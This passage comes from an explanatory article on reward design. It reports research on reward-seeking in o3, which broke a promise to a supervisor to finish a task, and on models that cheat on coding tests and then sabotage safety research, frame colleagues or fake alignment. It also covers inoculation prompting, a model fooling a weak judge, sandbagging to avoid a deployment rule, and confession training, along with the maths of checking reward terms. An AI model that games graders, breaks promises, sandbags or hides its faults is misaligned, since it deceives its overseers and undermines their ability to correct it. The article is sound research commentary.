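Simply telling a model what the grader wants is an unreliable test, because the model may disbelieve it or recognise the test. The researchers instead trained two copies of each model on invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the grader preferred one way of writing a piece of code and users preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

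how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it − how often it uses that style when users prefer it

The documents had to present the grader's preferences as conflicting with users' preferences, because a model that learns only that the grader likes a style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. Other versions replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.

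The researchers applied this to four stages of o3's reinforcement learning, from a capabilities-focused run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Its choices between users, leadership and the EU law changed comparatively little. The increase was smaller on two of the four main tests and uncertain for some pairings.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

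| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so it already behaved as if finishing the task was what counted. In one attempt the researchers picked out, it recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures, reasoned that the grader would run the tests, then made the promise and broke it. The model could work out what its developers would condemn, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had hoped, but it gave more weight to what the grader would reward.

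To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. On three other tests, the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. They also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On one style choice, cheating raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model, and from 2 to 15 for the other.

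The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run, and mostly from short coding tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Still, the late o3 model behaved rather like a worker who knows what the boss records and cares less about what the boss would prefer. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) goes further, arguing that economic models of employers and workers are the best way to study language-model agents that have hidden information and goals of their own. That argument is stronger for reward-seeking models than for agents that have merely learned a habit.

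### When the prompt permits cheating

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks whose tests the models could pass by cheating. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to go along with their training. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable (a technique called *inoculation prompting*), the models still cheated but did not show this wider misconduct.

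Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model. They changed the tests for 103 coding problems so that a correct solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code. The researchers then averaged ten measures of misconduct, including whether the model would fabricate a violation to frame a colleague.

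With an ordinary prompt, the five models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 for misconduct. With a prompt that permitted cheating, scores were much like those of models that had never learned to cheat. The reward was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the prompt.

Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could give this permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. Other documents linked cheating to judging actions by their consequences. As expected, models trained on these gave more answers that judged actions this way after they learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny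 think the documents could create a new association but not undo the existing one between cheating and wrongdoing. They tested only one model and one set of tasks.

Inoculation prompting also showed no clear benefit in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The researchers trained several open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models usually learned to cheat, but they did not consistently develop other misconduct. When the researchers compared six prompts on one small model, it misbehaved most on two tests after training with inoculation prompts. They trained the model only once with each prompt, so chance may explain the differences.

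Supervised fine-tuning provides further evidence. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on code that worked only for the test provided. When the training prompts asked for such code, the model later cheated less and wrote correct solutions more often when given ordinary prompts. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the content of the request mattered. The exact wording also mattered in an experiment on flattery, where telling the model to "Respond as if" the user's solution was correct was much less effective than telling it to "Behave as if" it was.

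The protection may also depend on the situation. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned with permissive prompts behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a later prompt resembled the one from training. Some later prompts triggered this even though they meant the opposite of the training prompt. Training on a model's own answers, or including its reasoning, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. These experiments didn't use reinforcement learning, so they don't show how often the problem occurs there.

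### Is this crowding out?

The experiments on prompts and those on crowding out both suggest that the same reward can have different effects depending on what accompanies it. But crowding out makes people less willing to do what they are paid for, whereas Jose and Stastny's models cheated almost every time by the end of training. The prompts instead changed how the models behaved in other situations, which is closer to the spread of the goblins.

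Permission also had opposite effects on the supermarket apprentices and the models. A bonus seems to have made absence more acceptable to the apprentices, and absence rose, whereas a prompt that made cheating more acceptable kept the models' other misconduct down. Parents in Haifa changed their behavior after only hearing about a fine, but the models changed through training on their own answers.

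Bluffing at cards may be a closer human comparison. Someone who bluffs because the game allows it has no reason to become less honest elsewhere, but someone who gets used to lying when the rules forbid it might. This is a guess about why permission helps, and the experiments don't show that a model has anything like a view of its own character.

To find crowding out in a model, researchers would have to reward something it already does, stop the reward, and show that the model then does it less than it did before the reward began. None of these experiments did that. The late o3 model's honesty depended heavily on what the grader rewarded, but this doesn't show whether training had weakened an earlier tendency to be honest for other reasons.

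## How can an added term be checked, and what can be used instead?

A designer can find many faults in an added term with arithmetic before training, but testing a model for crowding out would take expensive training runs.

### Add up the term along different routes

The first check is whether the term is potential-based. If the designer wrote it as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), they only need to confirm that γ matches the agent's discount factor and that Φ is zero wherever an episode can end. If they wrote it in another form, they can compare its sum along different routes.

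Without discounting, a potential-based term adds up to zero around any loop, but discounting changes the total slightly. If an agent leaves a state with a potential of 10 and returns two steps later, the total at γ = 0.99 is 0.99² × 10 − 10 = −0.199. Every two-step loop from that state, including standing still for two steps, must give the same total. A bonus of 3 for each forward step fails this test, because stepping forward and back earns 3 while standing still earns nothing. All routes from a state s to the end of the episode must also give the same total, which should be −Φ(s).

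If two routes have different totals, the term isn't potential-based. Matching totals prove that it is potential-based only if the routes cover every possible step. A term that fails this test isn't necessarily harmful, and a corrective term should fail it. A more useful check for a corrective term is to add up the combined reward around loops and look for a net gain.

Designers often don't check whether an added term preserves the optimal policy. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on training self-driving cars. In at least 13, the reward included guidance on how to drive as well as the results the designers wanted. One reward penalised changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The researchers studied eight of the 13 in detail, and none of the eight separated the guidance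 from the real objective or discussed whether the guidance preserved the optimal policy.

### Compare whole runs

A designer who adds a corrective term needs to know whether the combined reward ranks whole runs as people do. Knox and colleagues tested this by comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the rewards. Seven of those gave the crash a higher return, although one of the seven was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less.

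One of the seven rewards came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. The car earned 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It lost 2 for moving fully onto the sidewalk or into the other lane, and 0.00002 times the collision damage, which was measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The table assumes a 1 km route, a speed of 60 km/h, no discounting, and a crash that wrecks the car after it leaves its lane.

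| | Stay parked | Crash halfway | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Speed | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Damage | 0 | −0.00002 | 0 |
| Leaving the lane | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |

The weight on damage would have to exceed 501, about 25 million times its actual value, before crashing earned less than staying parked.

Even then, the reward could still favor driving when crashes are far too frequent. With a weight of 502, a crash earns −1, so all three runs are in the right order. But a car that crashed on 999 trips out of 1,000 would still earn slightly more by driving than by staying parked, because each safe arrival earns 1,003. Knox and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a car could crash before it would earn more by staying parked. By their method, this reward would need a damage weight of about a million for driving to earn more only when crashes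 are at least 1,000 km apart.

Another reward, for crossing an intersection, ranked the runs correctly. Crossing safely scored 0.8, waiting until time ran out scored −1, and crashing scored −10.1. On average, crossing therefore scores better than waiting if at least 84% of attempts succeed, even if the rest, about one in six, end in a crash. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the US.

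A much heavier penalty on collisions could stop an inexperienced agent from driving at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small weight on collisions and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

With many pairs of runs, a designer can summarise how well the reward agrees with people's judgements. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a score for this, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives it as

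(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the people rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the people's judgement. The score runs from −1 to 1. If the reward and the people agree on 19 pairs and disagree on one, the score is 0.9 whether the mistake concerns a bumpy ride or a fatal crash, so the designer should also look at the individual mistakes.

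Two rewards can agree on a set of comparisons and still lead to different behaviour. Damage weights of 502 and one million rank the three runs in the table identically, but only the second discourages crashing on most trips. The coefficient can also compare distributions of runs, so a designer can ask people whether they would accept, say, one crash in 1,000 trips. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) explains that no number of comparisons can reveal some differences between rewards. These differences are harmless if the rewards lead to the same behaviour.

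The main weakness of this check is that people compare only the runs they think of. Knox and colleagues therefore also recommend looking for results that the reward leaves out or counts twice. For example, a reward that omits passengers' comfort gives the car no incentive to brake gently, and one that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts the same damage twice.

### Measure the distance between two rewards

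A designer can compare two reward functions over a large sample of single steps instead of comparing selected runs. The comparison should ignore differences that cannot affect the best behaviour, such as an added potential or a doubling of every reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that makes this comparison in two stages.

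The first stage removes any potential. From the reward for moving from s to s′, EPIC subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′. It also subtracts a constant. A potential that raises the reward for entering s′ lowers the reward for leaving it, so the two effects cancel. The second stage finds the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is

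√((1 − ρ)/2)

This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. If the distance between the base reward and the combined reward is zero over every possible step, the added term leaves the optimal policies unchanged. For a corrective term, the useful comparison is between the combined reward and what people want, but designers rarely have that written down outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several reward models trained in different ways and looking for groups that agree.

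The EPIC distance depends on the sample, and it will look small if the sample contains few of the situations where the added term applies. The sample may also contain steps that are impossible in practice. A learned reward model was not trained on such steps and may score them inaccurately, as Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses samples that contain only a few of the possible steps.

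*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distances between rewards that ignore one more harmless difference. Suppose an action takes the agent left or right with equal probability. A reward of 2 for left and 0 for right is then the same, on average, as a reward of 1 for either. The EPIC distance between these rewards can be above zero, but the STARC distance is always zero. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. If the distance is small, a change of policy that is no worse under one reward cannot be much worse under the other.

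Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. They measured how closely the distance between two rewards correlated with the return an agent lost by optimising the wrong one. The correlation was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. In a simulated robot arm task, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimate was 0.90 for two rewards that differed only by a potential-based term, whose true distance was zero, and 1.71 for two opposite rewards. The estimates ranked the tested rewards sensibly but could not have shown that an added term was harmless.

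Neither distance depends on how the agent learns. Adding a brevity bonus of at most 0.0001 to a reward of 1 for correct answers would change the reward by only a tiny distance, but under GRPO even a bonus that small can strongly affect training.

### Checks that require training

During training, the designer should plot each part of the reward separately, along with a measure of success that isn't part of the reward. The total can hide a failure, as it did for the model trained on arithmetic problems, whose combined reward rose while its accuracy fell. Separate plots also help the designer tell whether bad behaviour comes from the reward or from poor learning. Knox and colleagues studied eight papers on driving for this purpose, but only three reported the agents' returns.

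Automatic warnings can help, but only where they suit the task. Besides the warning about high reward with little success, Wang and colleagues used one for rewards that might be too weak to guide the agent, triggered when the success rate and the average reward were both below 0.1. When they applied success-based warnings to simulated robots learning to run, a task with no clear point of success, false alarms led the language model to make the reward worse.

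If an agent does something odd, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recording of the run, changing it just enough to remove the behaviour, and calculating the return for both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

The designer can train another agent without the added term to find out whether the term is responsible. Scoring both agents with and without the term can then help show whether it changed which behavior is optimal or diverted learning. In the two invented cases below, the term lowers the base return from 10 to 6.

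| Agent | Base return | Combined return, case 1 | Combined return, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the term | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Trained with the term | 6 | 14 | 8 |

In case 1, the worse behaviour earns more combined reward, so the designer should change the term. This doesn't prove that the term has changed the optimum, because a third policy might earn more than either agent under both rewards. In case 2, the agent trained with the term could have earned more combined reward by behaving like the other agent but didn't learn to, so better training might be enough.

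The number of training runs needed to check an added term depends on the task. On the large DoorKey grid, Wang and colleagues found that success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between different reward functions, but only 0.3 between repeated runs with the same function. In the robot tasks they analysed, differences between repeated runs accounted for more of the variation, so comparing one run with the term to one without it could easily mislead.

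The designer should also try several weights, including some larger than the planned one. This can reveal a gradual trade-off or a sudden change, but it can miss a threshold between or above the tested values. In Klassen's row of four states at γ = 0.99, a designer who tried bonuses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would miss the switch at 4.02. If cutting the weight to a tenth makes little difference, as with the prediction bonus in Wang's household simulation, some other part of the training may be cancelling the weight's effect.

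Tuning the weights by trial and error may produce a reward that suits only the learning method and length of training used in the trials. Designers probably train the final agent for longer, so they need to test it separately. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error until the agent behaved well.

Some of those tests should cover behaviour that no term rewards. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who likes option A best, then B, then C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and seems to work perfectly. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the worst option. Tests should include situations where the best option is missing and situations where the added term doesn't apply. They will still miss faults that nobody thinks to test for, as OpenAI's tests missed flattery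 in GPT-4o.

### A limit instead of a penalty

A designer who only wants to guide an agent can gradually remove the advice or let it influence which actions the agent tries. A corrective term has to keep working after training. If it fails the checks above, the designer may need a different kind of correction.

Suppose a developer wants a model's answers to average no more than 600 words. With a fixed penalty, they have to guess the weight that will produce this length. They could instead set the limit directly and let the weight change during training:

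λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

This is the *Lagrangian* method. Here λ is the penalty's current weight, C is the measured quantity, d is the limit, and η sets how quickly the weight changes. The weight rises while answers are longer than the limit and falls when they are shorter.

For example, suppose an answer of x hundred words earns a reward of 20x − x². Without a penalty, the best length is 1,000 words. With a penalty of λx, it is 10 − λ/2 hundred words. The table starts from λ = 0 and uses η = 1.

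| Round | λ | Best length (words) | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | +4 |
| 2 | 4 | 800 | +2 |
| 3 | 6 | 700 | +1 |
| 4 | 7 | 650 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 625 | +0.25 |

The weight approaches 8 and the length approaches 600 words. In practice, the model and the weight change together in small steps. If harder questions later make long answers more valuable, so that an answer earns 30x − x², a fixed weight of 8 lets the length grow to 1,100 words. The adjustable weight would rise to 18 and bring the length back to 600 words.

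Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, compared fixed weights with the Lagrangian method on a classification task in which the model had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, spread over six orders of magnitude, as fixed weights and as values of η. None of the fixed weights came within a percentage point of the target, and the closest gave 74% accuracy. With the Lagrangian method, 15 of the 20 values hit the target, with 84% accuracy. A finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight, but each attempt takes another training run. Adjusting the weight made a run about 5% slower here and 2% slower in a second task. Neither task used reinforcement learning.

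For some limits, no fixed penalty works. Suppose a car can drive fast, earning 10 a day with ten near misses, or drive carefully, earning 4 with five. It can also stay parked, with no earnings and no near misses. The designer will accept up to five near misses a day. For careful driving to beat fast driving, the penalty per near miss must be more than 1.2. For it to beat staying parked, the penalty must be less than 0.8. No fixed penalty meets both conditions, but a daily limit of five near misses makes careful driving the best choice.

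But the limit has to apply to each day. If it applies only to the average, the car can drive fast every other day and stay parked in between, which earns more than careful driving and averages five near misses. Ramirez and colleagues give a mathematical example of a limit that no fixed weight can meet. The basic Lagrangian method doesn't settle on an answer there either, so they had to add a correction that damps its swings.

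Ramirez and colleagues recommend limits only for firm requirements, since a penalty suits a mild preference better. They acknowledge that a model can meet a limit in training and break it on new data. A limit also doesn't improve a poor measure, so a model limited to 600 words may still leave out steps it needs. But a limit makes compromises visible, because relaxing it means changing a stated requirement, while lowering a penalty's weight can pass for routine tuning.

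### Changing the other weights or the base reward

When a reward has several terms, the right weight for one depends on the others. In the CARLA reward, the damage weight must exceed 501 for a crash to earn less than staying parked, but if the designer halves the reward for progress, 251 is enough. Testing every combination of five values for five weights would take 3,125 training runs. The designer can rule out many of these combinations before any training by calculating and comparing what different outcomes, such as crashing and staying parked, would earn.

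Knox and colleagues propose using money as a common unit for driving rewards. The designer would set all the weights together by asking what a completed trip is worth and what a crash costs. Passengers, pedestrians and regulators may disagree about those prices, but they can discuss them more easily than a weight of 0.00002.

The designer may also be able to remove the fault from the base reward. The CARLA reward gives credit for distance even if the trip ends in a crash. If the car instead receives 1,000 on arrival and nothing for distance or speed, a crash scores about −2, which ranks below staying parked even with the original damage weight. The designer can still help the car learn by using the distance covered as a potential, which adds 1 per metre and subtracts the accumulated total when the trip ends.

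This corrects the order of the runs but not the tolerance for crashes. A car that crashed on 499 trips out of 500 would still earn slightly more by driving than by staying parked, so the damage penalty also needs a much larger weight. Once the base reward changes, the designer can no longer compare new agents with old ones by their returns alone.

### A separate reward for honesty

Adding a bonus to the same reward may not work when the behaviour it encourages reduces the agent's other reward. If a model gets a reward of 1 by cheating on a task and loses it by admitting this in its answer, a bonus of 0.5 for honesty won't make it admit the cheating.

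OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that avoids this conflict. After the model answers, it is asked for a confession, a second output in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, explains whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. The model can therefore keep the reward it earned by cheating and earn more by admitting it.

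OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke instructions without confessing 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of its answers, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

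The model could also try to fool the judge that scores its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the judge the truth is usually easier than fooling it. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming problem passes the tests 10% of the time and a cheat passes 50% of the time, so cheating earns more reward. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time. But a model that admits cheating can point to the code that does it, which is easy to check. Confessing honestly earns more reward than lying as long as the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time.

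OpenAI tested this by using the same weak model to judge both answers and confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. During training, the judge got worse at spotting failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. This is encouraging, though miscounted words are much easier to point out than many other faults.

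Later training made the model's confessions more complete in most of Barak and colleagues' tests. The confessions apparently got worse in a test where the model could deliberately score low to avoid a rule against deploying models with high scores. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

Confessions report misbehaviour but don't prevent it. Because the same network writes both the answer and the confession, rewarding them separately doesn't guarantee that training on one leaves the other unchanged. Barak and colleagues compared how well a monitor could detect particular influences on a model's behaviour from its confessions and from a record of its reasoning. The monitor often did worse with confessions, though they helped in some cases, and the researchers consider some of the tests a poor match for the method. They also warn that a model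 may answer honestly about the faults a developer asks about but not mention one that nobody thought to ask about.
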